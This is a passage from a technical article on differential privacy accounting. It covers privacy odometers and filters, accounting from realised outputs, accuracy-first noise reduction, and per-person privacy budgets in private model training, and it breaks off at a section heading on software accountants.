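An analyst who expects to end near a total of ε can choose y by setting the reading at V = y equal to ε, which gives y = (√(2 ln(1/δ′) + 2ε) − √(2 ln(1/δ′)))². The published formula has ε instead of 2ε under the first root. The odometer is still valid with this error, because any positive y works, but it is tightest at the wrong value of V. For a target of 5.757, the published formula tunes the odometer to about 27 queries at ε = 0.1 each instead of 100, and the reading after 100 queries is 6.91.

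The mixture odometer averages the supermartingale over many values of λ, as the 2016 proof did, with γ in the role of β. It keeps the sharper version of the resulting inequality, and the reading is

√( 2(V + γ) · ln( (1/δ′)·√((V + γ)/γ) ) ) + ½V.

The line of the filter odometer becomes a curve that stays close to the advanced composition bound over a wide range.

The stitched odometer cuts the range of V into geometrically growing stretches, fits a bound to each and divides δ′ among them. It starts working once V reaches a chosen value v_0, and then reads

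1.7·√( V · ( ln ln(2V/v_0) + 0.72·ln(5.2/δ′) ) ) + ½V.

Below v_0 the reading is infinite. A larger v_0 gives smaller readings later on, at the price of a longer wait.

The table shows the readings for pure queries at ε = 0.1, with δ = 10^−6 and n = 10^6. The settings are y = 1, γ = 0.032 and v_0 = 0.01, so the filter and mixture odometers are tuned to 100 queries and the stitched odometer starts at the first query. The bound in the last column holds only for a number of queries fixed in advance, so it is not an odometer.

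| Number of queries | Addition | 2016 odometer | Filter odometer | Mixture odometer | Stitched odometer | Advanced composition, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.41 | 2.94 | 2.01 | 1.93 | 1.71 |
| 30 | 3 | 5.97 | 3.57 | 3.30 | 3.45 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 11.1 | 5.76 | 6.17 | 6.58 | 5.76 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 81.5 | 33.9 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 302 | 315 | 109.7 | 112.3 | 102.5 |

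At 100 queries, the mixture odometer's bound is about 7% larger than the bound for a fixed plan. The odometer gives a smaller bound than addition from 37 queries onwards, while advanced composition under a fixed plan does so from 31.

Whitehouse and colleagues plot the odometers against V and find that each of the three new ones is tightest over some range, while the 2016 odometer never is. Their version of the 2016 odometer has different constants from the original theorem and would read about 9.3 after 100 queries instead of 11.1, so the plot, if anything, understates the improvement at that point. They also object that the 2016 reading depends on the size of the dataset, but the effect is slight. Going from a million records to a trillion raises the reading from 11.1 to 11.3.

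For very large V, the stitched odometer grows most slowly. Its leading term is √(V·ln ln V), which matches the law of the iterated logarithm. The mixture odometer grows as √(V·ln V), and the filter odometer grows in proportion to V. But with the settings in the table, the stitched odometer doesn't give a lower bound than the mixture odometer until both exceed 3,000, where differential privacy is meaningless. The paper warns against choosing an odometer by its growth rate, since people usually keep privacy losses small.

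Whitehouse and colleagues conjecture that their bounds essentially cannot be improved in general. A boundary that is tight early has to be looser later, and vice versa, because the chance of crossing at any time counts toward the same δ′. For random paths without jumps, Ville's inequality holds with equality, so the only slack comes from how far a single query can push the loss past the boundary.

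### Odometers built from Rényi filters

None of these odometers gives credit for subsampling, which matters greatly in private model training. Two groups have built odometers from Rényi filters instead.

Feldman and Zrnic proposed stacking filters. When the next query would exceed the current filter's budget, the data holder opens a new filter with a fresh budget. Lécuyer objects that the guarantee covers a stack of k filters only if k is fixed in advance. An analyst who decides how many filters to open based on the outputs can act as the stopping-time adversary, and a guarantee that held in that case would contradict the 2016 lower bound.

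Lécuyer nests the filters instead. They all start with the first query, and each has twice the budget of the one before. The odometer's reading depends on the smallest filter that would have allowed the whole run so far. Nesting also avoids wasting budget as a stack does, where a query too large for the budget left in one filter has to go into the next, leaving the remainder unused.

At order α, with |Λ| orders tracked at once, the budget of filter number f is

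B_f = 2^(f−1) · ln(2|Λ|/δ)/(α − 1),

and the reading at that order is

B_f + ln(2|Λ|f²/δ)/(α − 1).

The second term is the usual conversion from RDP, with a failure probability of δ/(2f²|Λ|) instead of δ. These probabilities sum to about 0.82δ over all filters and orders, so the data holder can use as many filters as the run needs. The analyst reports the smallest reading over all orders.

The best order for the 100 queries, among the 38 used in the paper's experiments, is 6.5. The queries' total RDP at that order is at most 3.25, which fits within the first filter's budget of 3.30. The conversion adds 3.30, giving a reading of 6.60. This is close to the stitched odometer's 6.58, although the method was designed for a different kind of mechanism.

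Lécuyer tested the odometer by fine-tuning an image classifier on CIFAR-10 after pretraining it on a different image dataset. Under a fixed plan of 50 passes through the data, every run would have counted as ε = 5.76, even if it stopped early. Accuracy was good after 20 passes, when the odometer read 4.7. The model reached 80% accuracy in 6 passes, with a reading of 3.24. A variant that started with more noise and reduced it when progress stalled needed up to 8 passes to reach that accuracy, but its reading was only 1.45.

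Whitehouse and colleagues argue that neither Rényi construction is a proper odometer, because neither gives a high-probability bound on the privacy loss at all times. They consider the 2016 definition more natural. The criticism is fair for stacked filters with a fixed k. It seems too harsh for the nested filters, because Lécuyer's main theorem bounds the probability that the loss exceeds the reading, for an adversary that chooses its parameters freely. Such an adversary can also stop the first time the loss exceeds the reading, so the bound covers all rounds.

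Using the privacy loss itself lets the bound in the 2016 definition vary from run to run, because the loss belongs to a single run. A Rényi parameter describes an average over all possible runs, so it can't take one value for short runs and another for long ones.

### What a reading does not promise

Suppose the threshold loop from earlier stops after 40 rounds at ε = 0.1 each. The mixture odometer, with the settings in the table, gives a valid reading of 3.81, slightly above the bound of 3.52 for 40 rounds planned in advance.

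A reading of 3.81 does not make the program (3.81, 10^−6)-differentially private. On another dataset, or with different noise, the same loop might run for 10,000 rounds and end with a reading of 109.7, so nobody could have promised 3.81 to the people in the dataset before the run. The reading is an ex post guarantee, and the interaction has no ex ante privacy level. Differential privacy requires an ε that is the same for every output, but the filter number f in the reading depends on the outputs. This conflicts with Lécuyer's remark that the nested-filter bound implies differential privacy with the reading as ε.

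The failure probability also applies to all runs together. If an odometer is valid at δ_g = 10^−6, at most one run in a million ever shows a false reading, but the runs that stop early can all be failures, as in the example with four or seven rounds.

An odometer can provide an ex ante guarantee if the data holder sets a limit in advance and refuses any query that would take the reading above it. The odometer then acts as a filter, and the interaction is differentially private with that limit as its ε. This usually wastes some of the budget. With a limit of 5.757, the mixture odometer allows 88 queries with ε = 0.1 each, while the approximate-zCDP filter allows 100. The filter odometer with y = 1 also allows 100, because its bound is tightest where the budget runs out.

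A data holder can use both tools on the same run. A filter with a budget of ε = 10, for instance, lets the data holder promise contributors that limit before the first query, and the odometer can show afterwards that a particular run used less. Every odometer described here computes its bound from the privacy parameters alone, so it gives the same reading whether the reports in a run all favoured the same dataset or cancelled out. An odometer that also used the realised outputs could distinguish these runs.

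## Accounting from the outputs that actually occurred

Suppose an analyst puts one secret bit through 100 rounds of randomised response at ε = 0.1. The mixture odometer reads 6.17 whatever the reports are. But a report of 1 and a report of 0 cancel exactly, so the realised privacy loss from the actual reports is 0.1 times the difference between the numbers of ones and zeros, which averages about 0.9. An odometer could show the realised loss instead and would always be correct.

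With a budget of 1, a filter that adds up the ε of each round stops after 10 rounds. A filter that also uses the reports can continue until one answer leads the other by 10, which takes about 92 rounds on average. The loss never exceeds 1 on any run, so the whole interaction is 1-differentially private, with no δ. Despite the extra rounds, the interaction is only as informative as a single report at ε = 1, because every run ends with a loss of exactly +1 or −1. Ten rounds planned in advance usually end with a smaller loss and leave some of the budget unused.

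### Which datasets the loss compares

Privacy loss compares two neighbouring datasets, and basing the comparison on the true one is unsafe. Suppose the filter stopped when *truthful* reports led by 10. The run would end with ten more ones than zeros if the bit were 1, and ten more zeros than ones if it were 0, so anyone who saw where it stopped would know the bit. The safe rule stops when either value leads by 10, which the filter can check from the reports alone. In general, the filter computes the loss for every neighbouring pair, in both directions, and acts on the largest value.

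Pan (2023), in *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting*, built a filter of this kind for local differential privacy, where noise protects each person's record before it leaves their device and any two possible values of the record count as neighbours. For every possible value, the filter stores the probability that this value would have produced the outputs so far. Before running a query, the filter checks every possible output, without using the person's true value. It rejects the query if any output would push the ratio of the largest to the smallest of these probabilities above e^ε, where ε is the budget.

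In one of Pan's examples, the record is a whole number from 0 to 10, and each query can multiply the ratio by at most 1.5. The budget allows a ratio of 2.25, enough for two queries under simple addition. The outputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which bring the ratio to 1.50, 1.15, 1.50 and 2.25 in turn, so the filter accepts four queries.

Pan also tested the filter on records with nine continuous values. Each query applied a random linear formula to the record at ε = 0.1, and the total budget was ε = 1. Over 50 runs, the filter accepted a median of 47 queries, compared with 10 under simple addition. For logistic formulas, which give an output between 0 and 1, the median was 21. The filter needs more computation than simple addition because it has to search the whole space of possible records for the largest and smallest probabilities. To save time, Pan checked queries in groups of ten.

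A central database with many people is much less favourable. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people have diabetes, and the data holder answers counting queries with Laplace noise. One pair of neighbouring datasets has one person with diabetes in the first and none in the second. Any answer above 1 is e^ε times as likely under the first dataset as under the second, so the loss for this pair rises by the full ε every time. The largest realised loss is then the sum of the ε values, so reading the outputs gains nothing over simple addition.

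### How halting on the realised loss can break the guarantee

The rules so far never let the loss exceed ε. A filter is much harder to design if the loss may exceed ε with probability δ. An obvious rule is to halt before any release that has more than a δ chance of pushing the realised loss above ε.

Taylor and colleagues show that this rule fails for their mechanism, which prints a secret bit with probability p and a blank otherwise. A blank has zero privacy loss, so if p is at most δ, the rule halts only after the bit has appeared. With p = δ = 10^−6, the bit has a 63% chance of appearing within a million rounds. The rule fails because it allows the full δ in every round, while differential privacy allows it only once for the whole interaction.

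Pan avoids this by working in two stages. The first runs an ordinary filter, which uses only the parameters, until it halts. If the realised loss is still within ε, the interaction continues in a second stage, under the rule that no possible output may take the loss above ε. Runs that have already exceeded ε stop after the first stage, and the others never exceed it, so the second stage adds no failures. However, the second stage accepts no queries with Gaussian noise, because a single output of such a query can have an arbitrarily large loss.

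The filter that Taylor and colleagues propose allows for δ directly by looking one step further ahead. The data holder chooses a maximum number of rounds N and two small probabilities, θ and δ̃, with

δ̃ + θ(1 − δ̃)N ≤ δ.

Each round then has three steps:

1. The analyst sends request i. Before looking at output i, the filter asks how dangerous request i + 1 could be.
2. The interaction may continue if, with probability at least 1 − θ over output i, the next release has at most a δ̃ chance of pushing the loss above ε. This must hold for every neighbouring pair and every permitted request.
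3. The data holder releases output i in either case. If the test failed, this output is the last.

Under the failing rule, a run could end because its last output was bad. Here, before anyone has seen output i, the filter decides that it will be the last, so the decision doesn't select for bad outputs. The last output pushes the loss above ε with probability at most δ̃, unless the output before it was unlucky. Each of the N rounds produces an unlucky output with probability at most θ, which gives the sum in the condition. For the mechanism that prints a blank, with p = 10^−8 and δ = 10^−6, setting θ = δ̃ = 10^−8 gives N = 99. Adding up the δ_i allows 100 rounds, so looking ahead doesn't help for this mechanism.

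The published test has a gap when θ is positive. It considers each possible next request separately, but the analyst chooses the request after seeing the output. Suppose the first mechanism prints a random number from 1 to m, where 1/m is at most θ, and the second prints the secret if the request matches that number. Any fixed request matches with probability only 1/m, so the test passes. An analyst who copies the number into the request learns the secret every time. To close the gap, the test should require that, with probability at least 1 − θ, no permitted request is dangerous after output i.

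This problem doesn't affect the paper's simulation, where every request is the same count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. With N = 48 and δ = 10^−3, the look-ahead filter continues while the realised loss is at least 4.02 below ε. This margin covers two outputs that the realised loss doesn't yet include, and the filter releases nothing if ε is below 4.02. With ε = 10, the Rényi filter allows 17 of these counts and the Gaussian filter, which the paper's comparison leaves out, allows 24. A standard approximation for random walks implies that about 88% of runs under the look-ahead filter get past 24 counts, and half reach 45.

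However, the simulation allows only two possible datasets. With 1,000 people and a true count of 500, the first answer has a loss of about 125 for the pair of datasets with counts of 1 and 0. The filter checks every pair, even implausible ones, so it would halt after two answers.

### Three levels of information

In a later paper, Taylor and colleagues ask how much any filter or odometer could gain by reading more. They distinguish three levels of information:

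- **Specification level.** Only the rules of the process, fixed before it starts. A number of rounds worked out in advance from a composition theorem is at this level.
- **Mechanism level.** Also the mechanisms run so far. Simple addition, the Rényi filter and all the odometers in the previous section are at this level.
- **Realisation level.** Also the requests and outputs themselves, as in Pan's filter.

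They classify a filter by the least information needed to determine its decisions, so a filter that has access to the outputs but doesn't use them still counts as mechanism-level.

The comparison between filters first discards the longest runs, up to a total probability of δ, and then takes the average number of releases. Without this step the comparison would be meaningless, because a filter that releases nothing with probability 1 − δ and otherwise allows a billion queries is (ε, δ)-differentially private whatever the queries are, and its average could be made arbitrarily large by allowing more queries.

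Their example for filters is a process in which most outputs reveal nothing. In each round, the privacy loss is +ε with probability about θ, −ε with a somewhat smaller probability, and otherwise zero. A filter that uses the outputs can stop after the first nonzero loss, so the total loss never exceeds ε. A mechanism-level filter can't detect a nonzero loss, so it can't use this rule. With θ = 10^−3 and δ = 10^−9, two releases have about a one in a million chance of a total loss of 2ε, which is far above δ.

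For ε = 1, the filter that reads the outputs provably averages at least 415 releases, while no mechanism-level filter can average more than 1.54. The bound of 415 is conservative, since the average wait for a nonzero loss is between 658 and 731 rounds.

Moving from the specification level to the mechanism level can matter just as much. In another process, each output reveals whether the next mechanism will be harmless or, with probability 10^−3, will print the whole database. A filter with access to the next mechanism stops before the database is printed and allows at least 631 releases on average, compared with at most 1.001 for a filter that has to fix its stopping time beforehand.

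For odometers, the measure is the largest excess of the reading over the true loss during a run, averaged over runs. Consider the same process with steps of size 1 instead of ε. The true loss L tends to drift upward because steps of +1 are more common than steps of −1. An odometer that uses the outputs can report |L|, the larger of the losses in the two directions. This is too high only when L is negative, and then by 2|L|. The chance that L ever falls to −j is e^(−j), so the average largest excess is at most 2(e^(−1) + e^(−2) + …), or about 1.16, however long the run.

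A mechanism-level odometer uses the probability of each step, but not whether that step raised or lowered the privacy loss. The spread of possible losses grows with the square root of the number of rounds t, and a valid reading has to cover most of that spread. With θ = 0.1 and a small δ, Taylor and colleagues' lower bound on the worst excess is about 0.12√t for long runs, which is 12 over 10,000 rounds.

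These processes were built to make the gaps as large as possible, and ordinary analyses may show little difference. For the central database with Laplace counts, accounting from the actual outputs gives no benefit. But when the realised loss is easy to compute, there is little reason to leave it out of an odometer. The reading depends only on outputs that are already public, so showing it reveals nothing more.

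### Filters that toss a coin

Taylor and colleagues prove that a deterministic filter cannot be both valid for every process and useful if it bases its decisions only on the loss so far and the mechanisms still to come. The counterexample is again the mechanism that prints a blank. After each blank, the loss is still zero and the mechanisms still to come are the same, so the filter must make the same decision. It either allows no releases or continues until the secret appears. Counting rounds or using randomness would solve this problem.

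A randomised filter can allow more releases on average than a deterministic one, even when both have all the information available at their level. Suppose δ is 10^−6, and the first release prints the whole database with probability 2 × 10^−6 and otherwise prints a blank. It is followed by 1,000 harmless queries. A deterministic filter at specification level must refuse the first release, because 2 × 10^−6 exceeds δ, and it stops before reaching the harmless queries. A randomised filter can toss a fair coin and allow the whole sequence on heads. The chance of printing the database is then exactly 10^−6, and the filter allows about 500 releases on average. The advantage grows without limit as the number of harmless queries increases. Taylor and colleagues prove similar results for the other two levels.

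The published version of this filter stops if the database appears, so its decision depends on an output. A filter that uses only the coin can continue after the database appears, because there is nothing left to protect.

This is a legitimate but unattractive use of the definition. Once the coin comes up heads, the people in the database face a risk of complete disclosure twice as large as δ suggests. Data holders who regard δ as a last resort may not want a filter designed to use all of it.

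### Paying only for the final accuracy

Many projects have a fixed accuracy requirement. For example, a company may need a model that is right 90% of the time and want the smallest ε that achieves this. In *Accuracy First*, Ligett, Neel and colleagues (2017) proposed starting with a very noisy result and reducing the noise until the result meets the target. The final ε depends on the data, so there is no useful ex ante guarantee. They defined the ex post privacy loss of an output as the largest loss over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. A mechanism is ex post private if it gives a bound for each output that the output's loss never exceeds.

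A simple way to search is to run a fresh private computation at ε = 0.1, then at 0.2, then at 0.4, for a total privacy loss of 0.7. Noise reduction lowers the total to 0.4, the privacy loss of the last result alone. The algorithm generates the results in reverse, first adding Laplace noise for ε = 0.4 to the true value. To get the result for ε = 0.2, it keeps the previous one with probability (0.2/0.4)² = 1/4, and otherwise adds more Laplace noise to it, at the scale for ε = 0.2. It repeats this step to get the result for 0.1. Each result taken alone has Laplace noise at the scale for its own ε.

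The analyst then sees the results from noisiest to most accurate and stops when one is good enough. The noisier results are post-processing of the most accurate one released, so they add no privacy loss.

Checking accuracy on the private data also adds to the privacy loss. Ligett and colleagues adapt AboveThreshold, a standard method that adds noise to the target once and fresh noise to each measured accuracy, and reveals only which result passes first. If the check has parameter ε_A and the search stops at level ε_t, the total privacy loss is ε_A + ε_t, however many results failed. With ε_A = 0.1, the total for the search above would be 0.5. Separate computations, each with its own 0.1 check, would bring the total to 1.0, although each check would be less noisy.

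### The Brownian mechanism

In *Brownian Noise Reduction*, Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) developed a version for Gaussian noise. Their mechanism adds the position of a continuous random walk to the true value. The walk's variance grows with time, so the analyst first sees the sum at a late, noisy point and then moves back along the same path to reduce the noise.

*Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* gives an equivalent description that needs no continuous random walk. For a count, it works like this:

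1. The data holder releases the count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 20, or variance 400.
2. The answer is 31, which is too close to zero for the analyst to be sure that there are any cases. The analyst asks for a standard deviation of 10, or variance 100.
3. The data holder draws a second noisy count, independent of the first, with variance 133.3. This value comes from the rule that inverse variances add: 1/400 + 1/133.3 = 1/100.
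4. The data holder publishes a weighted average, with weight 1/4 on the first count and 3/4 on the second. Its variance is 400/16 + 133.3 × 9/16 = 100.

At Rényi order α, a Gaussian count with variance σ² has a privacy loss of α/(2σ²). The two draws have losses of 0.00125α and 0.00375α, which add up to 0.005α, exactly the loss of a single count with variance 100. The ordinary Rényi and Gaussian filters therefore need no special accounting to count only the loss for the final accuracy, as long as the data holder combines the draws instead of discarding the earlier ones. Laplace noise doesn't work this way, which is why it needed its own algorithm.

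Whitehouse and colleagues bound the loss at the final noise level using curves that hold at every noise level at once with probability 1 − δ. The simplest curve is the filter odometer from the previous section. For a count, V is one over the current variance. If the analyst tunes the curve to a standard deviation of 10 and sets δ = 10^−6, the bound is 0.33 after the first release and 0.53 after the second. For accuracy checks on private data, they also reduce the noise in AboveThreshold as the search proceeds. The total loss bound is then at most twice what it would be with a public test set.

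### Post-processing and shared budgets

An ex post bound with δ > 0 can fail after post-processing. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* proves this for the definition that Whitehouse and colleagues use, which requires the loss to stay within the reported bound except with probability δ. Post-processing can merge outputs, as described earlier for filters, and this can push the loss very slightly above the bound with probability far greater than δ.

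The original definition by Ligett and colleagues, with δ = 0, does survive post-processing, but the Brownian mechanism doesn't satisfy it, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit on its loss. The paper therefore studies a Rényi version, which Ghazi and colleagues proposed independently in 2025. The mechanism returns a bound ε with its output, and the definition requires

average of e^((α−1)(L − ε)) ≤ 1,

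where L is the loss from releasing both the output and the bound. Including the bound matters because a value of ε that depends on the data can itself reveal something. This definition survives post-processing, and the Brownian mechanism satisfies it.

This accounting also works with filters. The paper proves that the returned bounds add up over successive mechanisms, and that if the total can never exceed a constant B, the interaction is (α, B)-RDP in the ordinary, ex ante sense. A data holder can therefore reserve budget for a search and recover what the search doesn't use. If 0.6 of the budget remains, an accuracy search may use up to 0.6. If it uses only 0.2, the other 0.4 is available for later queries. In 2023, Ryan Rogers and three co-authors had already studied how to switch between ordinary and ex post private mechanisms.

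One of the paper's experiments generated synthetic records from the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census data. The Brownian mechanism released summary statistics at up to seven levels of ε between 0.01 and 1, at order 20. After each release, the program trained a classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on real, private validation records. It stopped once a noisy measurement of the accuracy reached the target. The total privacy loss was the final ε plus 0.01 for choosing which statistics to publish. The accuracy check had its own ε of 0.01 but added nothing to the total, because no person's record was in both the training and validation data.

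The experiment had 50 runs with each of two accuracy checks. Adding Gaussian noise to every accuracy measurement generally gave more accurate final results. The sparse vector technique, the family of methods that includes AboveThreshold, stopped at smaller ε.

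## When each person's privacy cost depends on the data

A privacy filter for a central database normally assigns everyone the same privacy loss for a query, based on the largest effect that any record could have on the answer. Most people's records have a much smaller effect. Feldman and Zrnic give the example of a noisy average of incomes in a neighbourhood, where removing someone with a near-average income barely changes the result. Individual accounting bases each person's privacy loss on the effect that their own record can have.

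The difference can be large in private model training. At each step, the program computes each record's gradient, a list of numbers describing how the model should change to reduce its error on that record. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, the clipping threshold. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise and updates the model. Standard accounting assumes that every gradient reaches the threshold, but records the model already handles well usually have shorter ones.

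The length of a person's gradient depends on the current model, which depends on the noise from earlier steps. A person's privacy costs are therefore unknown in advance, even if the developer fixes the noise level, the clipping threshold and the number of steps before training starts. Fixed-parameter composition needs a cost for each step that holds for every possible earlier output. Usually, at least one possible model would give the person's record a gradient that reaches the clipping threshold, so that cost is the worst case again and the saving disappears.

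### A filter for every person

Feldman and Zrnic define a person's privacy cost at order α as the largest Rényi divergence, over all datasets that contain the person's record, between a mechanism's output with the record and its output without it. For a sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a person who contributes c has a cost of αc²/(2σ²), whatever other people contribute.

The data holder sets one budget B for everyone and keeps a separate running total for each person. Each round has three steps:

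1. The data holder computes every person's cost for the next mechanism, which may depend on the earlier outputs.
2. A person is active in this round if their total, including the new cost, is at most B.
3. The data holder runs the mechanism on the active people's records only, and adds the new costs to their totals. Everyone else's total stays the same.

When someone runs out of budget, the analysis therefore continues without their record. A person who misses one round can return for a later one if its privacy cost fits within their remaining budget.

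Suppose each query sums one number per person, between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A person who contributes 1 has a privacy cost of 0.005α per round. The cost is proportional to the square of the contribution, so a person who contributes 0.2 has a cost of 0.0002α, 1/25 as much. With a budget of 0.5α, the first person can take part in 100 rounds and the second in 2,500. Someone who contributes 1 for 50 rounds and 0.2 from then on can take part in 1,300 rounds in total.

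Koskela and colleagues built the same kind of filter for Gaussian differential privacy. Under it, the two people have privacy losses of μ = 0.1 and μ = 0.02 per round, and a budget of μ = 1 again allows them 100 and 2,500 rounds. The overall guarantee is ε ≈ 4.89 at δ = 10^−6, the same as for 100 Gaussian counts under the ordinary filter.

If the queries are counts, these settings let the data holder include each person in up to 100 of them, however many the analyst asks for. Feldman and Zrnic suggest using this method for an online platform that counts how many users take part in various activities. If most users appear in only a few of the counts, the platform could publish a new count every day for ten years and nearly everyone would stay within their privacy budget.

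### Why the total guarantee holds

Suppose a run with Alice's record and a run without it have produced the same outputs so far. Bob's privacy costs depend only on his own record and those outputs, so he is active in both runs or in neither. The same is true of everyone else except Alice, so the two sets of active records differ by at most her record. If she is active, the divergence between the next outputs is at most her cost. If she isn't, the mechanism runs on identical data and she loses no privacy at that step.

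Earlier outputs determine each of Alice's costs, and her total never exceeds B. The proof of the Rényi filter requires only these two conditions, so the divergence between the two runs is at most B. The argument works for every person and every dataset, so the whole interaction is (α, B)-RDP when neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one person.

Letting Alice's privacy costs depend on her record doesn't break the rule that privacy parameters must not depend on the raw data. The proof compares one pair of neighbouring datasets at a time, and within a pair her record is fixed, so her costs vary only with the outputs.

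Bob's privacy cost must not depend on who else is in the dataset. The data holder could often get a smaller figure by considering only the actual dataset instead of every dataset that contains Bob's record. But Alice's presence could then change Bob's cost, and therefore whether he is still active in round 51. The answer in that round would reveal something about Alice even if her own budget had run out long before.

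In local differential privacy, each person's device can run its own filter. When the budget runs out, the device should send pure noise, because visibly stopping would reveal something about the record. Regehr and colleagues note that measurement systems, including browser-based ones for advertising, also use individual accounting.

### Training on the leftover budget

Feldman and Zrnic tested their filter by training an image classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The filtered program ran as many steps as the privacy budget allows in ordinary private training, then continued for up to 35 more, using the records that still had budget and shortening their gradients further where necessary. It measured accuracy on the training data every five steps and kept the best model.

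The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs, without and with the filter, at δ = 10^−5. The first comparison uses settings tuned for ordinary private training. In the other two, the researchers deliberately chose a clipping threshold that was too high or a noise level that was too low, and reduced the number of steps to keep ε the same.

| ε | Tuned settings | Threshold too high | Noise too low |
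|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.29% → 93.64% | 84.47% → 92.25% | 86.88% → 91.20% |
| 0.5 | 94.62% → 94.90% | 92.07% → 94.30% | 92.37% → 93.86% |
| 1.0 | 96.25% → 96.25% | 94.45% → 95.33% | 94.35% → 94.50% |

With tuned settings, the gains are smaller than the typical variation between runs, and some of them could come from choosing the best of several models. At ε = 1, accuracy had already levelled off, so the researchers added no extra steps. The accuracy checks were not private, though Feldman and Zrnic estimate that making them private would use less than 1% of the privacy budget.

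The filter helps much more when the settings are poor. At ε = 0.3, raising the clipping threshold to 1.5 times its tuned value cut the number of allowed steps from 112 to about 50. Many records had gradients well below the higher threshold, so they had budget left for further training. Feldman and Zrnic argue that poor settings are hard to avoid when people choose the queries by hand or when the data stays on users' devices.

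Koskela and colleagues found the same pattern with hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. Their model predicted which of 25 acute conditions a patient had, with ε = 2.75 and δ = 10^−5. Filtering began after 50 passes through the data, and training could continue up to 100. With a tuned clipping threshold, most records had nearly used up their budgets by pass 50, and the extra training improved the results negligibly. The filter helped more when the threshold was five times too high. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the Rényi version of the filter to boosted decision trees.

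Individual accounting removes much of the speed advantage of training on small random batches. Even a record outside the batch loses some privacy, because the program could have selected it, so the program must compute every record's gradient at every step. Tran and colleagues show that filters based on exact accounting can fail for Gaussian noise on random batches, so a per-person filter needs a looser method, such as Rényi accounting.

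### Who ends up with weaker privacy

Individual privacy costs can also show how unevenly ordinary differentially private training protects people. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) adds up each record's Rényi costs over a training run and converts the total to an individual ε at δ = 10^−5, without changing the training method or dropping any records.

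On CIFAR-10, the individual values ranged from 1.0 to the worst case of 7.8, and about 35% of the images reached the worst case. On MNIST, which is easier to classify, only about 3% did. The median there was 0.43, compared with a worst case of 2.4.

The records with the highest ε were generally the ones the model fit worst. On every dataset, the correlation between a record's ε and the logarithm of its final training error was above 0.9. Groups with lower accuracy also generally had a higher average ε. In CIFAR-10, cats had the lowest test accuracy, and their average ε was 44.2% higher than that of cars, which had the highest. In a gender classifier trained on photographs of faces, the average ε was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy (Asian) than for the one with the highest (Indian). Giving a low-accuracy group more weight during training is a common way to improve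 its accuracy, but Yu and colleagues warn that this would weaken the group's privacy further.

These individual values are not guarantees, because the inequality that defines them holds trivially for any ε. Yu and colleagues define each value for the exact sequence of models that training produced before its last step, and with Gaussian noise any exact sequence has probability zero. In effect, they put the realised privacy costs into a formula meant for fixed parameters. The values are useful for comparing people, but a bound that holds with high probability would require an odometer for each person.

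An attack on models trained without differential privacy supports the ranking. The attack predicted whether a picture had been in the training data, and was right 79.7% of the time for cats but 61.4% for ships, the class with the lowest average ε. It did little better than chance for every class against models trained with differential privacy.

A filter makes individual privacy losses more equal, because records with low losses stay in training until they too have used up their budgets. Everyone has the same guarantee throughout, but people whose records were easy to learn lose the extra protection they would have had if training had stopped earlier.

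Accuracy can become less equal across groups at the same time. Koskela and colleagues followed five groups of 1,000 patients, defined by whether they had pneumonia, a heart attack or no condition. Once filtering began, the model's error fell for the group where it was already lowest and rose for the others. Koskela and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the groups with the weakest privacy instead of filtering.

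A separate form of individual privacy lets people choose their own budgets. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) examines systems that do this by sampling people's data at different rates. In these systems, a person's actual risk depends partly on the budgets other people choose, even when the formal guarantee holds. Participants can collude to choose budgets that expose a particular target.

### Later answers leave people out

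Suppose the noisy sums from earlier cover 1,000 people, of whom 100 contribute 1 every time and 900 contribute 0.2. The true total is 280. After round 100, the 100 large contributors have used up their budgets and are left out, so the answers centre on 180. The error of 100 is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, but the analyst can't tell from an answer alone that anyone is missing.

The first 100 answers include everyone, as they would under an ordinary filter. The later answers are a problem only if the analyst treats them as still describing the whole population. Feldman and Zrnic suggest privately estimating the number of active people from time to time and stopping when it falls too low. The analyst would then learn that about 900 people remain, but not how much the missing 100 would have contributed.

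Leaving records out does less harm when each query concerns only a few of them. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses per-document filters for a language model that answers questions by looking up private documents. Each document starts with its own ε budget, which shrinks only when the document's relevance to a question exceeds a fixed threshold. Once the budget runs out, the system stops using the document.

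Because the threshold is fixed, whether a document incurs a privacy loss doesn't depend on the other documents. This would not hold if only the 50 most relevant documents incurred a loss, because removing one of them would move another document into the top 50.

In two standard sets of 100 questions, most documents were among the most relevant for only one or two questions. Wu and colleagues report useful answers to hundreds of questions at a total ε of about 10, whereas counting every question against every document's budget could require an ε of 1,000. Related questions are harder because they draw on the same documents and exhaust those documents' budgets. For these, a second version of the method uses part of the budget to choose a separate threshold for each question, so that each question counts against fewer documents' budgets.

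### Keeping individual budgets secret

A person's remaining budget depends on their record, so publishing the budget can reveal private information. In the noisy-sum example, anyone who learned that Alice's budget ran out after exactly 100 rounds would know she had contributed 1 every time. The data holder therefore has to hide the individual totals and the list of active people.

Alice herself can safely see her own total. It depends only on her record and on outputs that the data holder has already released, so it reveals nothing more about anyone else. If her costs depended on the actual dataset, her total could reveal information about other people's records.

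The data holder can also publish noisy summaries of everyone's values. Yu and colleagues released the average and several percentiles at an additional ε of 0.1. For MNIST, the published average was 0.681, compared with a true value of 0.686.

Telling people their own ε values may also change who stays in the dataset. Yu and colleagues point out that groups with a high ε may ask for deletion more often, and that deleting some people's data can weaken the privacy of those who remain.

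## Correct accounting in software and long-running systems

Most people who use differential privacy let a software library add up the privacy losses. The part that does this, called the accountant, takes a description of each mechanism and returns a total ε for a chosen δ. Whether that total is a guarantee depends on how the analyst chose the parameters, which the accountant usually has no record of. For example, a developer who planned 300 training steps and one who stopped at 300 because the results looked good would both give it the same list of steps.

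### Four ways to account for one training run

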